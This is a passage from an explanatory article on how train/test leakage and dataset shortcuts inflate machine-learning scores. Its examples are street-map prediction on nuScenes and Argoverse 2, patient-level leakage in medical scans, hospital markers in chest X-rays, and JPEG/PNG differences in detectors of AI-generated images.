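The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on how densely the training images cover each street. On nuScenes, researchers usually train on two frames a second, because only those frames have labelled objects. A map label needs only the car's position, which the dataset also records for the frames in between. Lilja and colleagues could therefore train MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives, with about the same number of training steps. For Argoverse 2, which has ten frames a second, they made a sparse version by keeping every fourth frame. The scores were:

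| Dataset and split | Validation, sparse | Validation, dense | Test, sparse | Test, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, original | 61.5 | 86.4 | 72.7 | 87.5 |
| nuScenes, near | 26.7 | 27.2 | 26.2 | 26.9 |
| Argoverse 2, original | 63.4 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 65.3 |
| Argoverse 2, near | 49.5 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 55.2 |

The extra frames only fill the gaps along streets already in the data. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 5 m between two sparse nuScenes frames and 1.25 m between two dense ones. On the original split, many test images therefore gained a training image from almost the same spot, and the score rose by up to 24.9 points. On the near split, which tests on new streets, it rose by at most 0.7 points. If the network had learned from the extra frames to recognise lane markings in general, they should have helped there too.

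A harder test set cannot explain this result, because each comparison between sparse and dense training uses the same test images. The experiment shows that extra coverage of the test streets raises scores on the original split even when the model gets almost no better at mapping. It does not directly measure how much the usual nuScenes score, which comes from sparse training, is inflated. On Argoverse 2, the dense frames added 4.3 and 4.7 points on the original split and 3.6 and 2.6 on the near split, which means much of the gain carried over to new streets.

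Images of new streets helped far more than extra frames of old ones. When Lilja and colleagues added the near split's roughly 6,000 validation images to the training set, MapTRv2's test score on nuScenes rose from 26.2 to 28.7. The dense version, with about 84,000 extra frames, had raised the score by 0.7.

Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping*, thinned the training data instead, grouping images with nearly the same road layout and keeping one from each group. On the near split of nuScenes, MapTRv2 scored 25.0 with all the images and 25.1 with 43% of them. On the original split, cutting the images by half lowered its score from 61.0 to 56.7. They also drew random samples from the original training set, where even a sparse sample covers many of the validation streets. With only 2,184 images, MapTRv2 still scored 31.7 on the original split,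 more than the 25.0 it scored on the near split with all 27,840.

### Which conclusions survived

Lilja and colleagues report that the ranking of methods stayed largely the same. The four methods in the first table kept the same order on the nuScenes test set. On Argoverse 2, however, MapTR beat StreamMapNet by 1.3 points on the original split and lost to it by 4.4 on the near split.

Later methods show larger changes. In *MapLightning*, Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare their network with earlier ones on several splits. MapTracker leads AugMapNet by 76.1 to 63.6 on the original nuScenes split, but both score 27.5 on the near split. MapLightning leads the best earlier method by 1.6 points on the original split and 7.8 on the near split. Memorisation may have hidden most of its advantage on the original split, where any method that recognises the street can score well.

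These comparisons are slightly imperfect because the original-split scores come from each method's own paper, while Zheng and colleagues retrained most of the earlier methods on the near split, perhaps with settings that suited the original split better.

Some conclusions about network design did not hold up, including one about lifting, the step that converts camera images into a view from above. MapTR's developers had found GKT to be the best lifting method. When Lilja and colleagues repeated the comparison on nuScenes, GKT beat another method, BEVFormer, by 1.0 point on the original split but lost to it by 1.6 points on the near split. On Argoverse 2, the three methods they tested were within 0.7 points of one another on the near split, which is too close to give a good reason to prefer any of them.

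Lilja and colleagues also conclude that depth supervision, which trains the network to estimate distances as an additional task, helps less than its developers thought. Adding it to a plain MapTRv2 gained 3.2 points on the original nuScenes split, 0.6 on the near split and nothing on the near split of Argoverse 2. But adding it to a version that already had two other auxiliary tasks gained 2.3, 1.2 and 1.6 points on the same three splits. Depth supervision therefore seems to help on new streets when combined with other tasks, though the gains are small.

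Zheng and colleagues found that map accuracy fell on the near split when a network also had to estimate how uncertain each point on its map was. MapTRv2's score dropped from 26.7 to 18.0 and StreamMapNet's from 26.1 to 10.9. Earlier work had reported a negligible effect on the original split.

### Scores inside and outside the training area

Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026), in *AerialFusionMapNet*, divided the original nuScenes validation set by how much of each scene the training data covered. Their network receives an aerial photograph of the car's surroundings along with the camera images. It scored 84.4 on the whole set:

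| Part of the validation set | Images | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training area (at least 80% overlap) | 5,295 | 87.2 |
| Partly inside | 441 | 62.8 |
| Outside (at most 20% overlap) | 283 | 54.0 |

One trained network produced all three scores, so a difference in training data cannot explain the 33-point gap between the first and last rows. But the rows cover different streets, and the last row's 283 images come from only about seven drives, since a nuScenes drive has about 40 labelled frames. With a larger mapping area of 100 by 50 m, the scores were 90.1, 36.1 and 39.3. Here the network did slightly worse on partly familiar streets than on new ones, which suggests that the scores for the two small groups are uncertain.

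Lengerer and colleagues also trained and tested the network on separate sets of streets, and it scored 54.7, close to the 54.0 in the table. Its gap between familiar and new streets may not be typical of camera-only methods, because it also uses aerial photographs. Camera images of a street change from one drive to the next, but the aerial photograph of a given spot is always the same file, so on familiar streets part of the test input exactly duplicates the training input.

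### Familiar places and familiar road shapes

A model can fail on a new street because it wasn't trained on images of that street or because the road has an unusual shape. Hubbertz and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. For each validation image, they computed the distance to the nearest training image and the difference between its true map and the most similar map in the training set. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.72), because images from the same street have nearly the same map.

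They then selected validation images within 5 m of a training image and others farther away, matched so that both groups had equally familiar road shapes. They measured error with the Fréchet distance, which accounts for the order of points along a line. It is the length of the shortest leash that would let two people walk two lines, one each, from end to end without turning back. On the original nuScenes split, MapTRv2's median error was 25% larger in the far group than in the near group. For three other networks, the increase was between 24% and 57%. On Argoverse 2, the four networks' increases ranged from 7% to 22%.

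Without matching on shape, MapTRv2's median error rises much more, by 110%, from 1.94 m on the original split to 4.07 m on the near split. The 25% rise with matching probably understates what memorisation contributes. A model that has seen a street in training has also seen its exact shape. Few distant images have an equally close match, so matching on shape removes many of the validation images that a model could answer by recalling the training map. The 25% is therefore better read as the benefit of a familiar place beyond the benefit of a familiar shape.

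Road shape has a separate effect on scores. Hubbertz and colleagues built another split whose validation maps differ as much as possible from the training maps. On Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scored 64.0 on the original split, 49.5 on the near split and 34.1 on the new split, even though 5% of the new split's validation images were within 5 m of a training image. The researchers deliberately chose unusual roads for validation, so 34.1 does not estimate how MapTRv2 would score on an ordinary new street.

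### Leakage and the small variety of nuScenes

Lilja and colleagues conclude that nuScenes is too small to train current mapping methods, so it is unclear how much of MapTRv2's drop from 72.7 to 26.2 is due to leakage and how much to a lack of variety.

If the original score is used to claim performance on new streets, nearly all of the drop reflects inflation in that score. The near training set has about as many images as the original one, but its roads are somewhat less varied. This loss of variety probably accounts for a few points at most, since adding the validation streets to the training set gained only 2.5 points. An unlucky choice of test streets is also an unlikely explanation, since MapTRv2 scored between 20.9 and 26.7 on the near validation and test sets and on both versions of the far split.

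The model does so badly on new streets because the nuScenes training set lacks variety, which is why leakage can add so much to its score. The sparse version of Argoverse 2 has about as many training images as nuScenes, roughly 28,000, but MapTRv2 scores 52.6 on its near test set, twice the nuScenes score. The number of images therefore cannot explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues calculate that the original Argoverse 2 training set covers 3.46 km² in six cities, while the nuScenes set covers 2.00 km² in two, and they attribute the difference in performance to this greater variety. Differences in cameras and map quality may also contribute.

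The accounting formula for overlap gives a rough idea of how the two datasets differ. Let q be the share of test images within 5 m of a training image, and take the near score as the score on new streets, a_c. Then the score on familiar streets is

a_d = (A − (1 − q)·a_c) / q.

For MapTRv2, this gives (72.7 − 0.145 × 26.2) / 0.855, or about 81, on the nuScenes test set and about 79 on the Argoverse 2 test set. The same calculation gives 71 and 86 for the validation sets. These figures are approximate, since mAP is not a simple average over images and the near score comes from different streets. Still, they suggest that the network does well on familiar streets in both datasets and that the main difference is on new streets, where it scores about 26 on nuScenes and 54 on Argoverse 2. Argoverse 2 scores are less inflated because fewer test images overlap and each overlapping image gains less.

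A company whose cars stay on the streets in its training data already has a map of those streets, because it needed one to train the network. Its cars could work out their position and look up the map instead of relying on the network, which weakens any argument the company could make that the original split is the right test for its claim.

### Which split newer papers use

Researchers now use two separated splits of nuScenes, the near split and the StreamMapNet split, and scores on one can't be compared directly with scores on the other. Yuan and colleagues adopted the StreamMapNet split from earlier work by Roddick and Cipolla. They found 11% of its validation area in the training set, while Zheng and colleagues put the overlap at 2.1%, compared with 0.9% for the near split. Hubbertz and colleagues found no validation images within 5 m of a training image.

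Methods score higher on the StreamMapNet split than on the near split. MapTracker's score is 40.3 on the former and 27.5 on the latter, and StreamMapNet's scores are 33.9 and 26.1. An overlap of 2% is too small to explain MapTracker's 13-point difference. Hubbertz and colleagues attribute the higher scores to more varied roads in the training set, although the two splits also have different validation streets.

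Recent papers differ in which splits they use. Lengerer and colleagues use the StreamMapNet split as their main benchmark and report the original one for comparison with older work. Zheng and colleagues use the near split by default and give results on the other two in an appendix. They keep the original split for detecting vehicles and other objects, where a repeated street matters less. AugMapNet reports results on both the original and StreamMapNet splits. According to Zheng and colleagues, SparseMeXt, a 2025 method, has no results on either separated split. Its published score of 65.2 on the original split therefore gives little idea of how well it would map a new street.

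## Medical scans: the same patient, and marks left by the hospital

In medical imaging, a split must usually keep all of a patient's images together, because one examination can produce dozens or hundreds of them. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image layers of tissue, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) both record three-dimensional volumes. Developers often cut these volumes into flat slices, since networks for flat images need less computing power. Consecutive slices in one OCT dataset are about 18 micrometres apart and show nearly the same structures, with similar noise. An endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the body, produces a video, so its frames can leak in the same way as those of KoNViD-1k.

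One examination produces so many images that, after a random split by image, nearly every test image has others of the same patient in the training set. A patient's images usually share a diagnosis, so a network can classify a test image correctly by recognising the patient, without having learned any sign of the disease.

### Retina and breast scans

Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, compared splitting three public OCT datasets by slice with splitting them by whole volume or patient. The AIIMS dataset has 18,480 images of breast tissue from 22 people with cancer and 23 without. Srinivasan's dataset has 3,231 retinal images from 45 people, a third of them healthy and the rest with one of two eye diseases. Kermany's dataset covers three retinal conditions and healthy retinas in 5,319 patients, and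 its two versions have different test sets. The researchers trained LightOCT, a small classifier with two convolutional layers, 50 times on each kind of split.

They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing, even if one class is much more common than another. For two classes,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

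where TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative answers, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong ones. If the classes are equally common and the errors fall evenly on both, MCC equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so 95% accuracy gives 0.90. The results were:

| Dataset | MCC, split by slice | MCC, split by volume or patient | Accuracy, split by slice | Accuracy, split by volume or patient |
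|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIMS | 0.96 | 0.88 | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| Srinivasan | 0.85 | 0.43 | 89.9% | 60.3% |
| Kermany, version 2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 77.0% | 66.9% |
| Kermany, version 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 73.8% | 67.1% |

Splitting by slice therefore raised the MCC by 0.07 to 0.43. The gap on AIIMS looks small partly because there was little room for improvement. Splitting by slice removed about two-thirds of the errors on AIIMS, three-quarters on Srinivasan's dataset, and between a fifth and a third on Kermany's. Kermany's dataset has only about 20 images per patient, compared with 72 in Srinivasan's and 411 in AIIMS, which may be why recognising patients helped less there.

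The 0.43 is the least certain of these figures. Tampu and colleagues set aside 250 test images per class, which, at about 72 images per person, is only three or four people per class. Some of the gap could come from difficult test patients or from less varied training data.

Kermany's dataset came with a training/test split, so many researchers never chose their own. In version 2, 92% of the test images come from patients who are also in the training set, while version 3 has no such overlap. LightOCT scored 0.89 on version 2 and 0.64 on version 3. The two test sets contain different images, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

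The LightOCT results may also overstate how much leakage would raise the measured accuracy of a better classifier. LightOCT reached only 70% accuracy on version 3, where other researchers had reported 96% to 99%, in one case with the same network. Tampu and colleagues could not explain the difference. A classifier that really gets 96% of new patients right can gain at most four percentage points from leakage.

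### Brain scans with random labels

The effect can be much larger in brain MRI, where datasets often have only a few dozen or a few hundred people. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, took the eight most informative slices from each person's scan and trained three standard networks to separate patients from healthy people. The datasets were OASIS and ADNI for Alzheimer's disease, and PPMI and Versilia for early Parkinson's disease. In a further test, the researchers gave each person in OASIS a random label, which all eight slices shared. Averaged over the three networks, the accuracies were:

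| Dataset | People | Task | Split by slice | Split by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 200 | Alzheimer's | 96.7% | 67.0% |
| OASIS, ten small samples | 34 each | Alzheimer's | 99.2% | 55.4% |
| ADNI | 200 | Alzheimer's | 95.8% | 68.4% |
| PPMI | 200 | Parkinson's | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Versilia | 34 | Parkinson's | 95.5% | 49.4% |
| OASIS | 200 | Random labels | 94.8% | 51.1% |

With random labels, a network can learn only which person has which label, so it should score 50% on new people. The networks still scored 95% on the split by slice, so they must have recognised individual brains. Harder test patients cannot explain the gap, since nobody can predict a random label. Tampu and colleagues also trained on random labels, but scored the network against the true ones. Memorised random labels would rarely match the true labels more often than chance, so their test could hardly detect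 leakage, and its results were inconclusive.

Better training might narrow the gap for the real diseases. The networks fitted their training slices almost perfectly, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this overfitting could have raised the scores for new people. They cite a study of 666 people in ADNI in which the two splits gave 100% and 79%.

Yagis and colleagues also listed nine published studies of Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment that had clear leakage and reported accuracies from 90.5% to 99.9%. Since their own networks reached 95% on random labels, such scores are no evidence that a model can detect the disease. However, leakage does not always fully explain a suspicious result. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* (2022) describes an attempt to replicate a study that used functional MRI, which records brain activity,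 and reported accuracies as high as 99.99%. Splitting by slice brought the replication much closer to the original results than splitting by person did, but its median accuracy was still only 84%.

### Recent evidence and audits

*Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026) gives a better-controlled estimate for brain tumours. The researchers tested several final layers on top of a fixed network to see whether a small quantum circuit improves a classifier. They trained the same models on the same images with two sets of cross-validation folds, one leaky and one clean. Accuracy was 3.3 to 7.8 points lower with the clean folds. The drop was 3.9 to 9.6 points on images that had a copy in the leaky training folds, and 2.3 to 6.9 points on images that shared only a patient with them.

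The 750 images with neither kind of link serve as a control. Accuracy on them changed by an average of only 0.4 points, so the clean folds had not simply made the models worse. The quantum layer, the method under study, lost the most accuracy, so leakage had inflated its results the most. An earlier version of the paper estimated the inflation at less than half a point by comparing leaked with unleaked test images. The authors withdrew that estimate because the two groups came from different sources and their search had missed some duplicates. The same problem of unequal difficulty affected the simple comparisons on CIFAR and ImageNet.

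The fault is still hard to rule out in much of the literature. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a 2025 review, found that only 2 of 44 studies met all three of its criteria for credible results. The other 42 did not necessarily have leakage, since a study can fail a criterion for other reasons. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 review, found that about 31% of studies used slices or patches, and that few of those using 2D networks reported splitting the data by person. Some of the others may have done so without reporting it.

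### Frames of the same polyp

CVC-ClinicDB is a standard dataset for outlining polyps, growths on the bowel wall that can become cancerous. *A Benchmark for Endoluminal Scene Segmentation of Colonoscopy Images* (2016) traces its 612 frames to 31 video sequences from 23 patients, while *FCB-SwinV2 Transformer for Polyp Segmentation* (2023) counts 29 sequences. The 2023 paper notes that many researchers split the frames at random, typically 80/10/10, without indicating that they kept frames from the same sequence together.

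The average sequence in this dataset has about 20 frames, so a random split is practically certain to put frames from the same sequence on both sides. All the frames in a sequence show the same polyp, as *Colonoscopy polyp detection and classification* notes in explaining its split by video.

How much this raises the scores is less clear than in the MRI experiments. A network that has memorised a patient's diagnosis can repeat it for every slice, but a polyp's outline changes as the camera moves, so a network can't copy it from another frame. It can still learn that polyp's colour and texture, which would help to outline it.

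Image-level splits remain in use. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* (2026) follows a common division of CVC-ClinicDB into 550 development and 62 test images, and describes the two sets as disjoint only at the image level. *HSSAM-Net* (2025) reports nine independent runs with an 80/10/10 split. As with the car-park videos, repeating the split does not remove leakage if every run puts frames from the same sequence in both the training and test sets.

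This is easy to fix, because the dataset lists which video each frame comes from. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) used that list to divide the data into five folds of 100 to 104 frames and a test set of 106, with no video in more than one part. The dataset has more videos than patients, so some patients may still appear in more than one part, though perhaps with different polyps. The 2016 benchmark had already avoided this by splitting by patient. It combined CVC-ClinicDB with a smaller dataset and placed 20 patients in training, 8 in validation and 8 in test. *TRUE-Colon* (2026) similarly splits by case in SUN, a larger colonoscopy dataset with 113 cases.

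### Recognising the hospital from a chest X-ray

Even when a dataset is correctly split by patient, its images can still contain hospital markers. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University. They assigned each NIH and Mount Sinai patient to only one of the training, validation and test sets, and kept all the Indiana images as an outside test for pneumonia.

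Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. Technicians place a metal token in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and its style differs between hospitals. The network could also identify the hospital from parts of the image without the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

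Knowing the hospital helps predict the label because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai's images came mostly from patients too ill to leave the ward, and its positive labels also included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

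A model that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image already does well. If s₊ is the share of positive images that come from Mount Sinai and s₋ the share of negative ones, and ties count as half, then

AUC = ½ + (s₊ − s₋)/2.

Here s₊ is about 92% and s₋ is about 20%, which gives 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured. Their network, trained on X-rays from both hospitals, scored 0.931 on the combined test set. Within a single hospital, where knowing the source doesn't help, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It scored 0.815 at Indiana.

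Although its test score was inflated, the network trained on both hospitals may have been the best of the three at Indiana. Networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored 0.725 and 0.756 there. The differences are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

### Changing only the rate of disease

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% had pneumonia in every group, but the division between the hospitals varied. The third column below applies the formula above to each group, and the others give the networks' measured scores:

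| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC from hospital alone (calculated) | AUC on new patients, same hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Unequal disease rates raised the score on new patients from the same hospitals by up to 0.16, although the amount of data and the overall disease rate stayed the same. Scores at Indiana were lower with unequal rates, which suggests that the networks had learned less about the lungs. The drop at Indiana is less certain, because the margins of error there are almost 0.1 either way.

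Data from one hospital can contain the same kind of shortcut. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The pneumonia rate was 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% on the wards. The researchers noticed the reversal only afterwards, when they looked through the images.

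### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of everyone else from another. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, points out that most published papers took their negative images from a database of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could separate the two classes by telling adults from children.

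DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), call such a dataset near worst-case confounding, because an image's source predicts its label almost perfectly. They built one like those in earlier papers, with 408 images from publications and websites as the COVID-19 collection and 112,120 NIH images as the negatives. Their second dataset also joined two collections, but both came from the Valencia region of Spain. They kept each patient's images on one side of the split.

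The networks trained on the first dataset scored an AUC of 0.992 on new patients from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish data. DeGrave and colleagues expected the Spanish dataset to contain fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on it fell even further, from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first dataset. The margin above 0.5, the score for guessing, roughly halved, although a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School, where they worked, describes the drop as a halving of accuracy.

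To look for the cause, the researchers then exchanged the left-right markers of one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half, far more than when they exchanged random patches of the same size. A marker can therefore have a very large influence, though the researchers cannot tell from one pair how often it decides the answer. Smaller networks had the same drop in performance on outside data, as did the original networks after the researchers relabelled the Spanish images to count only cases with visible signs of disease as positive.

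Such models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Outside hospitals and balanced data

If a model relies on a hospital marker, testing it on new patients from the training hospitals cannot reveal this, because the marker predicts the disease as well for them as it did in training. Testing on images from an outside hospital can reveal it if those images lack the marker or if the marker relates differently to the disease there.

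A balanced design breaks the link within the original data. If the disease is equally common at every hospital, s₊ equals s₋ in the formula above and the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.5. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. Zech and colleagues' results show that this isn't enough if the rates differ, since both of their training hospitals supplied positive and negative cases. The example of the wards and the emergency department shows that scanners and departments must be balanced too.

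Scoring each hospital separately is an easier check that needs no new data. It would have revealed the problem in Zech's combined score of 0.931, but it is impossible for the early COVID-19 datasets, because a source with only positive cases has no negative cases to rank them against.

A model's score can drop on an outside test for reasons other than a hospital marker. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that their COVID-19 model scored 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. Part of the drop that DeGrave and colleagues measured may therefore be ordinary distribution shift.

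A shortcut can also work at the new hospital. If all hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable X-rays will score well at any of them without having learned much about the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on outside data too. They conclude that even the 0.76 may partly reflect shortcuts. They recommend examining which parts of an image a network uses, as well as testing it elsewhere.

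Later work suggests that better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 paper, describes networks that each test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates positive from negative images. Both properties separated the images in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other cues, since each network tests only one property.

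Some developers now include outside hospitals from the start. *Assessing generalisability of deep learning-based polyp detection and segmentation methods* describes a 2021 contest that supplied training frames from five hospitals and kept frames from a sixth for testing. Scores do not always fall far on data from outside hospitals. In *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* (2026), a model that sorts throat images into low and high risk had an AUC of 0.89 on the internal test set, 0.85 on Greek data and 0.88 on Spanish data. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the Spanish set had only 150 images, so the test could have missed a moderate drop there.

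## GenImage and Chameleon: file properties that give away the label

A detector of AI-generated images classifies a picture as a photograph or the output of an image generator. Researchers train and test detectors on both kinds of image, which they usually get from different sources. The photographs come from a website or an older dataset, while the generated images come from programs that write files in their own format and a few fixed sizes.

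If every photograph is a JPEG and every generated image is a PNG, the two classes differ in file format in the training, validation and test sets. Even a group split doesn't remove this kind of shortcut, as happened with the early COVID-19 datasets. By the formula for hospital markers, classifying images by file format alone would give an AUC of 1.

### What JPEG compression leaves in the pixels

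Converting all the files to one format does not remove this cue, because JPEG compression changes the picture itself. It splits an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then divides each weight by a step size, listed in a quantisation table, and rounds to a whole number. With a step of 10, a weight of 37 becomes 4, which decodes to 40, and any weight between −5 and 5 becomes 0. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, and they grow as the quality setting falls.

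A decompressed JPEG image therefore has weights clustered at multiples of the steps, less fine detail than the original, and faint edges between blocks. PNG is lossless, so saving the image as a PNG preserves these traces. A network can learn them even without access to the file name or header.

### GenImage: JPEG photographs and PNG generated images

GenImage, a large dataset from 2023, combines the ImageNet photographs with a similar number of images from eight generators. Researchers usually train a detector on one generator's images and test it on all eight. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the two classes differ in compression and size. The photographs are JPEG files of many sizes, most saved at quality 96 out of 100. The generated images are PNG files that are 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels square. Five other datasets had a similar difference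 in compression. In one of them, the photographs were also PNG files, but most had previously been JPEG files.

Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet50 detectors on the original GenImage files. Each detector was almost perfect on images from the generator it was trained on. When they compressed the test images at quality 95, average accuracy over all pairs of training and test generators was 53.9%, close to chance. Accuracy was this low because the detectors now classified most generated images as photographs.

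The researchers tested the detectors on uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no generator marks for compression to destroy. The detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.5% of these photographs before compression, 94.8% after JPEG compression at quality 95, and 100% at quality 60. Since the improvement could not have come from removing generator marks, the detector must have been treating compression as a sign of a photograph. It must also have used other cues, because it classified most of the uncompressed photographs correctly.

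Image size can matter even though ResNet50 receives every picture at 224×224 pixels. Resizing shrinks a 450-pixel-wide photograph by half but a 256-pixel-wide generated image by only an eighth, and the two degrees of shrinking leave different traces. Grommelt and colleagues looked for this effect in detectors they had trained on equally compressed images, and found that the detectors did worse on photographs close in size to the generated images they were trained on. The detector trained on 128-pixel generated images, for example, classified most photographs correctly except those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. Some size ranges contained very few photographs, so the overall trend is more reliable than the result for any single range.

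### Results after constraining compression and size

For the equal-compression training set, Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs saved at quality 96 and compressed the generated images to match. The new detectors coped better with compressed test images:

| Compression of test images | Trained on original files | Trained with equal compression |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
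| Quality 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| Quality 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

They then constrained size too, using only photographs with sides of 450 to 550 pixels and images from the three generators that produce 512-pixel output. Average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a newer network, although the training set had shrunk by three-quarters.

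Removing a shortcut can raise a score because a shortcut helps only if it also holds in the test data. A detector that has learned to associate 512-pixel images with generators gains nothing from that association on 128-pixel images. Where the sizes did match, the constraint lowered scores. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images lost about 7 points on Wukong, which also generates 512-pixel images. The smaller training set may account for some of that loss, but the original score probably overstated how well detectors transfer between generators with the same output size.

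The 11-point gains come only partly from better training. The researchers also compressed the generated test images at quality 96 for the new detectors, which had been trained only on compressed images. They did not constrain image sizes in the test sets, so size may still have helped raise the scores.

Equalising compression alone also slightly improved transfer between generators. Grommelt and colleagues had not expected this, because all eight sets have the same JPEG/PNG difference. They suggest that generators trained on JPEG photographs imitate compression traces. A detector might then learn to tell real traces from one generator's imitations, which would help little with images from another generator.

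### Detectors that have not learned the cue

Some detectors need no training on labelled examples. One type uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it. Many generators produce their pictures with the rebuilding half of such a network, so another pass through the same autoencoder changes a generated image very little, while it changes a photograph more.

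Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested this method on 800 photographs and 700 generated images from GenImage. With one way of measuring the change, heavy compression appeared to help, raising the AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. But the photographs were already JPEG-compressed and the generated images were not, so compression affected the two classes differently. When the researchers first saved every image at JPEG quality 95, the gain halved, and nearly all of the rest came from a single generator. Scores without heavy compression changed by at most 0.01, so the difference in format had distorted the conclusion about robustness much more than the main score.

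*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) found a far larger effect with a related method, which measures how much an image's embedding changes after the image passes through an autoencoder. On the original GenImage files, an autoencoder unrelated to Stable Diffusion seemed to detect 90% to 97% of the images from Stable Diffusion and Wukong. After Pandey saved all images as JPEGs at quality 95, the same autoencoder detected 16% to 25%. A detector can evidently benefit from the difference in file format without having learned it from labels.

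The choice of photographs can also change which detector looks best. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) tested existing detectors against several photograph collections. One detector, DIRE, measures how well a generator can reconstruct an image, and its developers had built their dataset from JPEG photographs and PNG generated images. On pictures from the generator DALL·E 2, DIRE's AUC was 0.999 against JPEG photographs from COCO and 0.447 against uncompressed photographs from RAISE. Averaged over all the generators tested with each collection, DIRE's AUC was higher than that of another detector, Corvi2023, on COCO (0.997 to 0.948) but lower on RAISE (0.455 to 0.893).

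Compression does not fully explain DIRE's results. DIRE also scored only 0.534 against photographs from LSUN, which are JPEGs too. The collections differ in size and content, and Cozzolino and colleagues did not vary compression alone.

### Later datasets

Some recent work still uses different file formats for real and generated images. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) uses JPEG photographs and PNG generated images in its main tests. In an additional check, the detector trains on PNG versions of both classes, and its accuracy stays high on PNG and JPEG test images. The detector is therefore unlikely to depend on file format, but the check does not test whether it depends on image size.

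Two JPEG collections can also differ in their compression settings. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which all the photographs share one quantisation table and all the generated images share another, so anyone could tell the classes apart by reading the file headers. One detector's AUC on that set was 0.996, but the researchers cannot tell how much of that score comes from signs of generation and how much from compression.

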